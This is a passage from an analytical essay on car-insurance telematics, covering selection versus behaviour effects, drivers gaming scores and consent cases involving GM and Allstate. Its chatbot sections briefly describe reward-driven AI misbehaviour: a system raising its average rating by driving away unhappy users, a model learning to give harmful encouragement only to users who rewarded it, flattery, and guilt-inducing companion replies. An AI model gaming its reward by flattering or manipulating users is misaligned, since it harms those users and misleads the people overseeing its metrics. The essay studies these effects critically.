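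None of the three insurance-style trials measured the effect of being watched, because the app recorded every group from the start, including the controls. They show what feedback and rewards add for people who already know they are being recorded. In the AAA Foundation trial, the control group's overall score stayed flat for months, so the app's presence alone did not steadily improve scores. It might have caused a brief improvement at the start, before anyone could measure it. Jin cites research on teachers who returned to their normal behavior within about a day of a camera appearing in the classroom. If drivers are similar, being watched can't alone explain a reduction in claims that lasted for months, though a device that keeps beeping may be harder to forget.

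The finding about attention probably applies to AI systems better than the finding about money does. A chatbot or feed can't usually pay its users, but it constantly affects what they notice. The scores in the AAA Foundation trial steered drivers away from working on their phone use, though the researchers didn't intend this.

### Why some changes lasted and others didn't

The studies disagree about whether safer driving continues after a programme ends, but each had a different kind of ending.

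| Study | Length of programme | What stopped | What continued | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Vasserman | Up to about five months | Recording and feedback | Only the discount already earned | Claims rose and stayed higher over the next year |
| Delgado and colleagues | 7 weeks | Comparisons and rewards | Recording | No detectable effect over about 40 days |
| Ebert and colleagues, game and prizes | 10 weeks | Messages, game and prizes | Recording, and a discount for less handheld phone use | Effect still present at 25 to 65 days |
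| Ebert and colleagues, four scores | 12 weeks | Feedback and the safety reward | Recording, and $5 a week for keeping the app working | Overall effect still present over six weeks |

After the prizes ended in the 2021 trial, drivers could still lower their insurance price by staying off their phones. The control group had the same discount, so the discount alone doesn't explain why the other groups did better. But those groups had spent ten weeks reading about it and still had a reason to use what they had learned. In the 2019 trial, phone use didn't affect the price, so drivers had no financial reward for staying off their phones once the researchers stopped paying them.

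How long a programme runs may also matter, because habits take time to form. The researchers lengthened the second trial partly because of a study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a simple habit, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. The two programmes whose effects lasted ran for 70 and 84 days, and the one whose effects faded ran for about 50. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and Vasserman's drivers had the device for longer than any of these programmes ran, and their claims still went up afterwards.

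The studies may disagree less than they seem to. A programme can have both a lasting effect and a temporary one, as the invented example with 44 claims showed, and Jin and Vasserman's method finds only the temporary one. Their result is therefore compatible with drivers keeping some of their improvement. The trials had short follow-ups, and some of their estimates were imprecise. For the group that had reduced its phone use the most, Delgado and colleagues' data are compatible with anything from a lasting reduction of 44 seconds per hour to an increase of 23 seconds.

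Ebert and colleagues suggest that the drivers in the AAA Foundation trial had formed habits and cared about safety for reasons other than money. If so, the programme might have changed their preferences as well as their behavior. They did keep driving more safely for six weeks without the reward, but people can keep a habit without caring about it, and these drivers knew the app was still recording them. The only drivers in the table who weren't recorded afterwards were in Jin and Vasserman's study, and their driving got worse.

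A better test would compare crashes among randomly assigned groups after everyone had deleted the app. None of the trials could do this. Delgado and colleagues had no claims data, and the AAA Foundation trial had only around 360 drivers per group, of whom 72 in total reported a crash, at about the same rate in every group. If about 5% of drivers crash over 18 weeks, a trial would need roughly 6,500 drivers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in crashes. A large insurer has enough customers to run a trial of that size.

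## How much of the improvement is selection or gaming?

Drivers who accept monitoring make fewer claims than drivers who decline it, but monitoring causes only part of the difference. Careful drivers are more likely to sign up, and some less careful drivers quit once they see their scores. Drivers can also raise their scores without driving more safely, and sometimes by driving more dangerously.

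### Splitting the gap in claims

In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers who completed monitoring in their first six months made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers in that period than unmonitored drivers did, after adjustment for everything the insurer uses to set prices. By comparing periods with and without the device, the researchers attributed 9 of those 14 claims to changed behavior and the other 5 to selection.

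To write this as a formula, let Y₁ be the claims a driver would make with monitoring, and Y₀ the claims the same driver would make without it. Then

E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | declined] = (E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | joined]) + (E[Y₀ | joined] − E[Y₀ | declined])

−0.014 = −0.009 + (−0.005).

The first bracket is the behavior effect, which compares how the people who joined drove with how they would have driven without the device. The second is the selection effect, which compares how the people who joined and those who didn't would have driven without monitoring. Dividing 0.009 by 0.014 gives the 64% that Jin and Vasserman attribute to changed behavior.

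Unmonitored drivers made about 45 claims per 1,000. Similar drivers who joined made 31 with monitoring and would have made an estimated 40 without it. The 40 can't be observed, so Jin and Vasserman infer it from the same drivers' claims after the device was removed. This assumes that without monitoring their claims would have followed the same trend as everyone else's, and that they went back to their old driving completely.

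The selection effect is whatever remains, so it includes any lasting improvement that the method misses. If such an improvement really accounted for 2 of the 5 claims, the share due to behavior would be 79%. Jin and Vasserman acknowledge that learning could make selection look larger than it is. They found no signs of learning in a test based on drivers' earlier speeding violations, but that test is indirect.

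In later periods, when nobody had a device, the drivers who had joined still made 4 or 5 fewer claims per 1,000 than those who hadn't. That gap fits a selection effect of 5 claims per 1,000, though a lasting improvement would produce the same gap.

The 64% is also imprecise, and the data support only a rough estimate of about two thirds. If the behavior effect were 8 or 10 instead of 9, which is within the usual margin of error, the share would be 57% or 71%. The gap in the first six months is also 12, not 14, in the regression that produced the 9, and using 12 would make the share 75%.

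### Who joined, who quit and who left

Economists call this pattern advantageous selection, because the people who sign up cost less to insure than the company would have expected. Insurers usually worry more about adverse selection, in which people who expect to need insurance buy the most of it.

Estimates of how much safer the joiners were to begin with vary with the calculation. Among drivers who stayed with the company for 18 months, those who finished monitoring made 11% fewer claims afterward than the rest. A comparison covering only the first six months after monitoring gives 22%. Jin and Vasserman themselves estimate the selection effect at 17% using a rough calculation and 21% using a model of drivers' choices in three Midwestern states.

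The drivers who joined differed widely in risk. After monitoring ended, the fifth with the best scores were 60% safer than unmonitored drivers, while the fifth with the worst scores were 40% riskier. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next six months. The device had therefore measured differences that persisted after it was removed and that the insurer's other data did not capture.

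Some fairly risky drivers evidently joined as well, perhaps because they didn't know they were risky. For *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View*, Quintero and Benenson (2019) interviewed one former customer of a usage-based programme and 17 people who had never had such a policy. They concluded that only people who consider themselves good drivers are willing to join. That excludes few people, since more than 80% think they drive better than average, according to research that Delgado and colleagues cite.

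Quitting filters drivers more effectively. Of every 1,000 people who started monitoring in the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, 270 did not finish. About 262 of them dropped out during a two-month grace period, when the company told drivers what discount they were heading for and let them leave without a penalty. After that, anyone who quit got the largest possible surcharge. Crashes don't seem to have been why drivers quit, since only 13 of the more than 10,000 claims by monitored customers came within a week of the customer dropping out.

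Drivers who quit the programme made only 4% fewer claims than those who never joined, while those who finished made 22% fewer. Together, these figures imply that everyone who started made about 17% fewer claims than the people who declined. An insurer that reported results only for finishers would add five points to that figure without making anyone safer. Jin and Vasserman count quitters as unmonitored, on the grounds that these drivers reversed their decision after learning what joining would get them. This avoids overstating the programme's reach.

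Drivers can also leave the company, and between 5% and 20% of customers did so after each six-month period. Monitored drivers who got a surcharge or no discount reacted more strongly to their renewal price than unmonitored drivers did, while those with a discount reacted less. A price increase is therefore more likely to make someone with a poor score leave. The insurer's average improves when that person leaves, even if they crash just as often after switching to another company.

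Profits can mislead in the same way, because an insurer could make money just by attracting safer drivers. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the programme raised the insurer's profit by $7.90 per driver per year and lowered its competitors' profit by $6.20, so most of the company's gain came from its rivals. Customers gained $11.60, which brought the total benefit to $13.30. Without the change in driving, the total fell to $4.80, so most of the benefit to society came from safer driving.

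### Would everyone respond as volunteers do?

Jin and Vasserman's estimate of the behavior effect applies to people who chose monitoring and finished it. They expect the effect would be smaller across the whole population, because people who declined may be less able to change how they drive. For example, someone who has to drive home from a bar job at 2 a.m. can't do much about a score that penalises night driving, so they have less reason to sign up than someone who can easily brake more gently.

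The researchers found no systematic difference in how much different kinds of joiners improved, but this is weak evidence about people who stayed out. Compulsory monitoring might also do more for risky drivers, since careful ones have less room to improve. In Delgado and colleagues' trial, the second-heaviest quarter of phone users cut their use the most, but the heaviest quarter didn't change at all, so having room to improve may not be enough.

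Volunteering also affects what a randomised trial can show. Progressive emailed 17,663 customers about Delgado and colleagues' trial, and 2,109 of them, or 12%, enrolled. All of those who enrolled had already volunteered for the company's monitoring programme, and the invitation told them the study would test whether the app could help reduce distracted driving. Random assignment made the six groups similar to one another, but not to the 15,554 customers who didn't enrol. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have been more willing to change than typical customers.

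The best-performing group held their phones for 56 fewer seconds per hour of driving. The average for everyone invited would also be 56 seconds if the customers who didn't enroll would have responded equally well, but only about 7 if they wouldn't have responded at all. Delgado and colleagues suggest that applying their programme to the whole country could mean up to a billion fewer hours of distracted driving a year. They multiply 56 seconds by the 70 billion hours Americans spend driving, which assumes that everyone responds like the volunteers in the best group. If only 12% did, the total would be about 130 million hours.

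Low participation shrinks the effect of an insurance programme too. In the three states Jin and Vasserman modelled, about 16% of eligible new customers took part, so 160 out of every 1,000 would have the device. A reduction of 9 claims per 1,000 drivers would prevent between one and two claims among those 160, out of the roughly 44 that all 1,000 customers would otherwise make. A programme that makes its participants much safer would therefore reduce total claims among new customers by only about 3%.

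### Driving for the score

Some drivers respond to a score in dangerous ways. One person Quintero and Benenson interviewed expected drivers with imperfect scores to try a new driving style on every trip and to pay less attention to the road while doing so.

Most of those interviews were about what people expected, so the researchers also read 186 customer inquiries about BonusDrive, a programme for young drivers run by the insurer Allianz in Germany. Eleven described driving dangerously to get a better score. One customer had angered other motorists by driving at 20 km/h on a winding federal highway to get a good rating, but apparently did not get one.

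Eleven out of 186 is about 6%, but this isn't an estimate of how many drivers behave this way, because people write to a help forum when something has gone wrong. The most common complaint, in 39 posts, was about a score that seemed incorrect. A driver who raised their score by running a yellow light would have no reason to write in.

Hard braking is a particularly problematic measure because it is sometimes the safest thing to do. According to Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*, many programmes penalise drivers for slowing by 6 to 8 mph within one second. In the organisation's 2021 track tests, one tester slowed by 6.6 mph in a second and called it "just a typical stop". Even slowing by 11 mph in a second was far gentler than an emergency stop.

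Consumer Reports' car experts warned that such a low threshold could lead people to roll through stop signs or speed up when a light turns yellow. The insurer Nationwide disagreed, arguing that the rule encourages drivers to leave more distance and that only an above-average number of hard stops lowers a score much. Both could be right. Leaving more distance is the best way to avoid hard braking over several weeks, but it doesn't help a driver who is already close to a light when it changes and can avoid the penalty only by driving on.

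At least a few drivers have taken risks to protect a score. Torque News quotes a Progressive customer whose company vehicle had a Snapshot device that chimed at every hard stop. The customer said it encouraged "rushing through yellow lights to avoid getting dinged". Similarly, the Tesla owner quoted by Vice didn't brake for a cyclist. These accounts don't show how often drivers do this.

The earliest formula that Tesla lists gave drivers a reason to accelerate through yellow lights instead of braking hard. Starting from a perfect score, a driver lost about two points for each percentage point of braking time that counted as hard. The formula didn't include speeding, so accelerating through a yellow light didn't lower the score. Later versions penalise driving above 85 mph and ignore hard braking at yellow lights that the car detects. But Tesla says the car may miss a light in bad weather,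 in the dark or when something blocks its cameras, so drivers can't be sure that braking hard at a yellow light won't lower their score.

Vice attributes the gaming partly to Tesla's openness about how the score worked. Quintero and Benenson blame secrecy, because drivers who don't know the criteria have to guess, and they recommend that insurers explain the criteria. A driver who guesses wrong may crawl along a highway for no benefit, but publishing the rule lets drivers find its loopholes. Publishing is safer when the easiest way to raise the score is also a safe way to drive, and Tesla's early formula did not meet that condition at yellow lights.

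In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, dangerous responses were probably not common enough to cancel out the benefits. Monitored drivers made fewer claims, and their scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. If the scores had mostly reflected tricks, they would have been poor predictors. The programme told drivers which habits counted but not how much each one mattered, so these results offer only limited reassurance about programmes whose rules are easier to exploit.

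### Changing the record

Other kinds of gaming change only what the insurer sees, not how the customer drives. Phone apps sometimes record a passenger as the driver, or the driver as a passenger, so most programmes let customers correct a trip, according to Consumer Reports. In the app Delgado and colleagues used, drivers had five days to relabel a trip.

Suppose someone drives for 10 hours and holds a phone for 40 minutes, or 240 seconds per hour. If 30 of those minutes came during two half-hour trips, relabelling both as passenger trips would leave 10 minutes of phone use in 9 hours, or about 67 seconds per hour. The recorded figure would fall by 72% without any change in the driver's actual phone use.

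Drivers in Delgado and colleagues' trial could earn money this way. The researchers had planned for this and repeated their analysis using every trip that the app had originally labelled as driving, even if the customer later relabelled it. The same three groups still had significantly lower phone use than the control group, so relabelling doesn't explain the main result. An insurer could run the same check, but it can't simply remove the option to relabel, because some customers would then pay for a friend's bad driving.

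Drivers could raise their scores a lot under Tesla's early formula by driving extra laps around the block. The formula measured hard braking as a share of all braking above a low threshold, so more gentle braking diluted a bad record. A driver with 3 seconds of hard braking out of 60 and no other penalties scored 87, and another 60 seconds of gentle braking would have raised the score to 95.

### Do fewer claims mean fewer accidents?

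Claims are harder to game than scores, but Jin's objection still applies because claims depend on whether people use their insurance after an accident as well as on how they drive. Many accidents never become claims, especially when the customer must first pay a deductible or when a claim would raise later prices.

In Jin and Vasserman's data, a claim raised the renewal price by 10% to 50%, and the average premium for all cover was $632 every six months. A driver with a $500 deductible who did $700 of damage to their own car would receive $200 from a claim. If the claim raised an average premium by 20%, the driver would pay $126 more at each renewal, so the increases would exceed the $200 by the second renewal.

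A change in reporting can look like a change in driving. If a group of drivers has 50 accidents and reports 90% of them, the insurer receives 45 claims. If the group still has 50 accidents but reports only 70% of them, the insurer receives 35 claims, a 22% drop with no change in the number of accidents.

Jin found that ride-hailing drivers held their phones just as much after the company cut their insurance. Earlier studies found that claims respond to financial incentives, and Jin suspects that some of that response was a change in reporting rather than behavior. That is plausible, but phone use is only one risky behavior, and drivers may have changed others.

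Underreporting of accidents is a smaller problem for Jin and Vasserman's behavior effect. They counted only liability claims, and monitored and unmonitored drivers faced the same price increases after a claim. Underreporting could explain the result only if monitored drivers became less willing to report accidents when monitoring began and more willing again when it ended. It is a bigger problem for the selection effect, because people who pay for small accidents themselves to keep a clean record may also be more likely to sign up for a discount, and they would look safer than they are.

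Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, used differences in when monitoring programmes started across US states to look for benefits to drivers, and found "a meaningful impact" on fatal accidents. Road deaths don't depend on anyone filing a claim. Comparing states also deals with one kind of selection, because a careful driver who switches insurers changes both companies' averages but not the state's number of deaths.

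There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Jin and Vasserman report that the programme they studied began up to four years later than the date given in a 2019 paper by Reimers and Shiller, which took its start dates from public filings. They also cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. Even if 4% of drivers had 30% fewer fatal accidents, total deaths would fall by only about 1.2%, which is hard to detect amid normal yearly variation.

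### A chatbot whose unhappy users leave

AI companies that track an average rating can mistake the loss of unhappy users for an improvement. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 600 rate it 9 out of 10 and 400 rate it 4. The average is 7. After an update, 250 of the unhappy users leave. The other 750 give the same ratings as before, but the average is now 8.

As with the insurance claims, the change has two parts:

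change in average = (stayers' average now − stayers' average before) + (stayers' average before − everyone's average before)

1 = (8 − 8) + (8 − 7).

The first bracket is zero because nobody who stayed became more satisfied. The whole increase comes from the second bracket, which depends only on who left. To calculate this, the company needs each person's ratings over time, including people who have since left. The total number of users isn't enough. If 300 new people arrived and also gave an average rating of 8, the company would have 1,050 users and could easily conclude that the update was a success.

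If the stayers' ratings had risen, the company would still need to find out whether the chatbot had improved or its users had changed. They might have become less critical, for example, or come to enjoy flattery. Different data would point to different explanations:

| Evidence | Unhappy users left | The chatbot improved | The users changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers' ratings of new answers | Same as before | Higher | Higher |
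| Stayers' ratings of a fixed set of old answers | Same as before | Same or lower | Higher |
| Outcomes nobody rates, such as whether the chatbot's code works | Same as before | Better | No better |
| Earlier ratings from people who left | Lower than average | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

The old answers are useful because they don't change. If people rate the same answers more highly than they did a year ago, their standards or tastes have probably changed. All three things can also happen at once. Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version would help show what the update caused, as long as the company also counts the people who leave each group.

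A learning system rewarded for its average rating could make the mistake worse, because it could raise the average by driving away dissatisfied users, much as the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' toy news site changed who visited. Rewarding the sum of all ratings would remove this incentive, since the sum in the example falls from 7,000 to 6,000 when the 250 people leave. But the system would then gain from keeping people who want to go, which could favor guilt-inducing replies like those researchers found on companion apps.

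## What did the drivers agree to?

A driver who signs up for monitoring to save money may have agreed to only some of what follows. The device records trips, the insurer uses the record to set a price, and the beeps and the discount change how the person drives. A driver could accept one of these and object to another.

In January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, finalised an order settling its case against General Motors (GM) over driving data. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". GM must first explain what it will collect, why, and who will receive it, and it cannot do so only in its terms of service. It must also offer a simple way to withdraw consent. The order binds only GM, but its four elements (disclosure, a real alternative, a limited scope and the ability to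 withdraw) can be applied to any monitoring programme.

### The terms of an opt-in programme

The company that Jin and Vasserman studied told new customers which habits counted against them, as well as the average renewal discount and the range, but it did not disclose the formula. A nurse who worked nights would therefore know that night driving hurt the score, but not whether five late trips a week would turn a discount into a surcharge.

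The company had some reason to keep its formula secret, since a published one is easier to game. The two-month grace period partly made up for what customers didn't know, because drivers saw a forecast of their discount while they could still leave for free. A trial with a personal forecast may be more useful than a formula to someone who can't predict their own score.

Drivers also had a real alternative. Every state in the study required liability insurance, but people could decline monitoring and still buy the same cover. Jin and Vasserman found that prices, before monitoring discounts, were identical for people who joined and people who didn't. The company hadn't raised its prices when it introduced the programme either, so people who declined missed a discount but didn't pay more than before.

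The drivers agreed to a narrow use of their data. The company used the recordings to set its own renewal prices, not to handle claims, and its privacy policy barred it from sharing data that identified a driver. The people Quintero and Benenson interviewed saw the main disadvantage of such programmes as the chance that somebody would use their data for another purpose, such as marketing or catching traffic offences.

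A narrow scope also has a disadvantage, because a safe driver can't take a good score to a rival insurer. Jin and Vasserman used their model to estimate what would happen if the company had to share its scores with competitors. Rivals would try to win over the safest drivers, so the company would earn less from identifying them. It would offer a sign-up discount of 8.3%, compared with 22.1% if it kept the data and set its most profitable prices. Fewer people would join, and the average customer would be about $2.50 a year worse off than under those prices.

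The terms for withdrawing were the weakest part of the agreement. Drivers who quit after the grace period paid the maximum surcharge. Without some penalty, drivers could have waited until a bad score was certain and then left, but the surcharge also applied to people who quit in month three because they found the beeping unbearable. Even drivers who finished could not withdraw their score, which kept affecting their renewal price after the device was gone unless they changed insurers.

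The FTC's order forbids GM from making a product worse to penalize someone for withdrawing consent. A surcharge for quitting looks similar, but the order refers to a product's quality and functions, not its price.

Leaving an insurer doesn't always mean its device is removed, either. Green, Romanovitch and colleagues (2020), in *The public health implications of telematic technologies*, interviewed 12 young drivers in the UK, where insurers often install a "black box" in the car. One had switched insurers but still had the first company's box in the car. The driver found this "weird", though only when it came up in the interview.

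### What the $93 measures

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring. They inferred this figure from customers' choices, using a model of what each customer could expect to gain or lose by joining, given the customer's risk, the discounts and the competing prices. Fewer people joined than the money alone would predict, so the model adds a cost of being monitored that is large enough to explain the difference. For half of customers, this cost lies between $80 and $105.

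In the first year, the discounts were worth less than the $93 cost. The average sign-up discount was about $17 and the average renewal discount about $27 every six months, for a first-year total of $44. Someone who stayed for a second year would save another $54 and come out slightly ahead. But the model assumes people look only one year ahead. If they look further, they were turning down more money, so the cost that explains their refusal must be higher than $93.

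The $93 reflects the effort of driving carefully, the bother of plugging in a device and any mistaken beliefs about the programme, as well as any concern about privacy. Jin and Vasserman can't separate these, so the figure doesn't measure how much drivers value privacy. None of the 12 drivers Green and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about data privacy, and Quintero and Benenson cite earlier research in which small rewards were enough to get people to share their driving data. Some customers may not have thought about the offer. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the average customer passes up $284 a year by not switching to another company, which suggests that people pass up money for many reasons.

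In the three states where Jin and Vasserman estimated these costs, about 84% of eligible new customers did not take part. Whatever the reasons, people probably don't feel forced to accept an offer that most of them decline. And when so many people decline, including plenty of safe drivers, an insurer learns very little about a person from the refusal.

### When saying no becomes a signal

That protection can disappear as monitoring spreads. In an invented example, an insurer has five equally large groups of drivers. Each driver in them costs the insurer $400, $450, $500, $550 or $600 a year, depending on the group. The insurer can't tell the groups apart, so everyone pays the average, $500. Then it offers monitoring, which reveals each driver's cost. Monitored drivers pay their own cost, and the rest pay the average cost of the unmonitored drivers.

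If nobody minds the device, the two cheapest groups join at once. That raises the price for everyone else, which gives the next group a reason to join:

| Groups that have joined | Price without monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| $400 and $450 | $550 |
| $400, $450 and $500 | $575 |
| $400, $450, $500 and $550 | $600 |

Economists call this unravelling, and Jin and Vasserman trace the idea to a 1981 paper by the economist Paul Milgrom. Drivers in the $500 group used to pay $500 without a device. Now they have to accept one to keep that price, or pay $100 more. They are no riskier than before and can still refuse, but refusing costs more because other drivers accepted the device.

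Suppose instead that everyone dislikes monitoring enough to accept it only if it saves them at least $93. Only the $400 group joins, because it saves $100. The unmonitored price rises to $525. The $450 group could then save only $75, so it doesn't join and the process stops. Drivers' dislike of monitoring therefore partly helps people who want to refuse, because it keeps some good drivers in the unmonitored group.

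A rough calculation suggests that declining to join was a weak signal of risk in the real programme because so many customers declined. If 16% of customers join and they were already 21% safer than the rest, by the model's estimate, then those who decline are about 3.5% riskier than the average customer. If 80% joined and the gap stayed the same, those who declined would be about 20% riskier than average, though the gap would probably change as more people joined.

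Jin and Vasserman give several reasons why the company didn't charge people for refusing. Besides the $93, they note that customers facing a surcharge could switch to a competitor, and no other insurer in the three states offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. Some state regulators also disliked price increases of any kind. The researchers calculate that even without pressure from regulators, the most profitable surcharge would have been only 2.7%, or about $10 on the average liability premium.

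Those conditions may not hold now. Several large insurers run monitoring programmes, and JD Power's 2026 figure for US customers with usage-based policies is 20%, well above the market share of under 4% that Jin and Vasserman cite for monitoring in 2014. Still, most customers don't have such a policy, so having none is hardly a sign of bad driving.

Advertised discounts don't show whether refusing monitoring has become more expensive. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance*, many insurers offer as much as 30% or 40% off for monitoring. With a 30% discount, a $1,000 policy costs $700. But if the insurer charged everyone $900 before it introduced monitoring, people who refuse now pay $100 more than they used to. Finding out whether an insurer has raised its base price this way would require its prices from before and after, which Jin and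 Vasserman had for one company. There appears to be no public figure for how many American drivers pay such a surcharge.

Refusing a black box is expensive for some young drivers in the UK. Green and colleagues interviewed one who could get insurance for £1,000 with a box or £2,500 without it. That driver had a choice in the sense that both policies were on sale. Another turned down a box because saving £100 did not justify a ban on driving between 1 and 4 a.m. The second driver was much freer to refuse than the first, but twelve interviews are too few to show which case is more typical.

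### General Motors and the second screen

In the programmes described so far, people at least knew that an insurer was judging their driving. The FTC's *Complaint* concerns drivers who allegedly did not know this. It is against GM and its subsidiary OnStar, which provides connected services such as navigation and emergency help in GM cars.

According to the FTC, dealers enrolled buyers through a series of screens. The first presented OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement for buyers to accept. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that declining would switch off all services, including automatic crash response. The second screen offered maintenance and safety alerts together with an unrelated feature called Smart Driver, with a single button to accept both. The third summarised the buyer's choices, listing the alerts but not Smart Driver.

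GM presented Smart Driver as a way for people to assess their own driving, with badges and streaks to earn. The FTC alleges that GM also sold records of hard braking, speeding and other events to Verisk and LexisNexis, two companies that compile reports for insurers. Many drivers found out only after an insurer refused to cover them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. One driver told GM's customer service, "you're making me pay more to my insurance company".

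On this account, almost none of the conditions for consent were met. The screens didn't mention the sale of data. Buyers couldn't accept the alerts without also accepting Smart Driver. Insurers made decisions using data that buyers had apparently shared to improve their own driving. People who didn't know they had enrolled had no reason to withdraw.

These remain allegations, because GM settled without admitting or denying them and no court tested the evidence. The FTC said it had "reason to believe" GM had broken the law. Some of the evidence is GM's own wording, which the FTC quotes from the enrollment screens and privacy statements. GM had ended its agreements with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and discontinued Smart Driver that June.

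The FTC approved the final order by two votes to none. For five years, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies, which include Verisk and LexisNexis. For 20 years, it must get consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies and safety research. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can't use one button for several again. The order gave GM 180 days to start asking for consent, so that requirement should have been in force by late 2026.

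Two industry groups asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. One of them, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, argued that it could harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The point about smaller insurers has some force, because a carmaker's data could spare them the expense of their own devices. Jin and Vasserman put the cost of running the programme they studied at $35 per monitored driver. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers could still send their data directly to insurers through apps and devices. Drivers who ask for the discount can therefore still get it. After the five years, GM may share the data again if drivers agree.

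### Allstate and software inside other apps

Texas makes a more serious accusation against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, describes tracking software that other companies could build into their phone apps. People who downloaded one of those apps allegedly installed Allstate's software without knowing it. Insurance Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025) reports the state's claim that Allstate and Arity gathered location data on more than 45 million people, used it to justify higher prices and sold it to other insurers.

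If this is true, those people also couldn't correct mistakes, such as trips recorded when they were passengers, because they didn't know the records existed.

Allstate rejects the accusation, saying that people consent in a simple and transparent way and that it follows the law, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* (2025). Texas filed the suit in January 2025, and by late 2026 there seemed to be no public report of a final ruling or a settlement. Yahoo Finance's *Allstate Privacy Lawsuit Puts Telematics Data Practices Under Investor Scrutiny* reports that a federal judge let a privacy suit about phone tracking by Allstate go ahead, but that decision does not establish that the claims are true.

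### Recording, pricing and change

The three cases differ most clearly in what people had agreed to.

| Case | Recording | Pricing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Vasserman's programme | Drivers chose it | Drivers chose it without seeing the formula | The company named the habits it rewarded, and the device beeped |
| GM's Smart Driver, as alleged | Many drivers didn't know they had enrolled | GM didn't mention it when drivers enrolled | GM offered feedback, badges and streaks |
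| Arity's software, as alleged | People didn't knowingly accept it | People didn't knowingly accept it | People couldn't respond to a score they didn't know about |

A driver can reasonably want any one of these without the others. Someone who buys a car with automatic crash response wants it to send its location after a crash, but may not want an insurer to see every hard stop. One of the young drivers in the UK welcomed the change in behavior, because feedback helps "to get you into the habit of driving safely at the start". Another cared only about the price and ignored the feedback, since any savings would come too late to matter.

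The drivers' agreement to change also had limits. Customers in the opt-in programme knew the company wanted them to brake more gently, but they had not agreed to start speeding up at yellow lights to protect their scores. The company presumably hadn't intended that either.

Jin and Vasserman point out that when a car insurer records driving, the recording can give drivers a reason to drive differently only if they know about it. Secret recording may help an insurer match prices to risk, but it can't lead anyone to drive more safely for a discount. An insurer that wants fewer crashes therefore has a practical reason to tell drivers about the recording.

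In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, however, warnings about a chatbot's tactics made it much less persuasive. A company that profits from such influence would therefore have a reason not to disclose those tactics.

### A chatbot whose terms mention none of this

Suppose a chatbot's terms of use don't mention recording, pricing or change. For a chatbot, recording means keeping conversations and ratings. There may be no renewal price, but the company can still use the record to decide how to treat someone, such as which advertisements or answers to show them. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement only to the small group of users who rewarded it. A user who had agreed to "personalised answers" would not have expected that.

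Change is the hardest of the three to disclose. An insurer can list the habits it rewards because it chose them, but a chatbot company may not know what its model has learned from the reward. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have warned users about GPT-4o's flattery when it had no test for flattery. A company can at least tell people what it rewards, such as thumbs-ups or time spent, and publish tests of how those rewards affect them.

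Opting out also achieves less for chatbot users. A driver who declined the device avoided the recording, the personal score and the beeps. A chatbot user who forbids the company to train on their conversations protects their data, but still talks to a model that other people's ratings have shaped. The closest equivalent to an unmonitored policy would be a version trained without user ratings, at the same price and with the same features.

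Under the FTC's order, GM may withhold a function from someone who refuses consent only if the function technically needs the data. The same rule could help distinguish unavoidable losses from penalties for refusing when people use chatbots. A chatbot can't remember earlier conversations unless the company stores them, so it would be fair for people who refuse storage to lose that memory. The company doesn't need to train on those conversations for the chatbot to answer the next question, so giving slower or worse answers to people who refuse training would be a penalty. The rule on separate consent would require separate choices about memory, training and advertising.

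Withdrawing consent would have to cover more than data. A company can delete a person's chat history, but not an opinion the person formed while using the chatbot. Turning off X's ranked feed didn't undo the follows the feed had led to. Users may also come to like how a system has changed them, but approving of the change afterward doesn't mean they consented to it.

A two-month trial might work better than a longer set of terms. Few of the drivers Green and colleagues interviewed knew much about how the black box worked or took any interest in it, and chatbot users probably won't study a reward function more closely. But the insurer's customers got a personal forecast while they could still leave for free. A chatbot company could similarly show users how often the chatbot had sided with them in disputes and how often a version trained without ratings would have, then ask whether they want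 to continue.

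## What separates legitimate influence from manipulation?

Consent alone can't separate legitimate influence from manipulation, because nobody agrees in advance to every influence on them. A passenger who warns a driver about an oncoming truck doesn't ask permission first. Philosophers usually compare manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation is neither, but the same is true of wearing a good suit to a job interview, so a definition of manipulation also has to explain why the suit is harmless.

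Three influential accounts each pick out a different feature of manipulation: people can't see it, it doesn't engage their capacity to reflect, or it gives them faulty attitudes. Five cases help to compare the accounts:

- An insurer openly offers a discount for gentle braking.
- A ride-hailing company sends one text message to a driver who keeps holding a phone.
- Researchers offer drivers a weekly reward and describe any shortfall as a loss.
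- A carmaker sells driving data without the driver's knowledge, as the FTC alleges GM did.
- A chatbot flatters people because users gave flattering answers high ratings.

### Influence that people can't see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The weakness could be a common bias or late-night loneliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026), Susser and his colleagues count an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become so.

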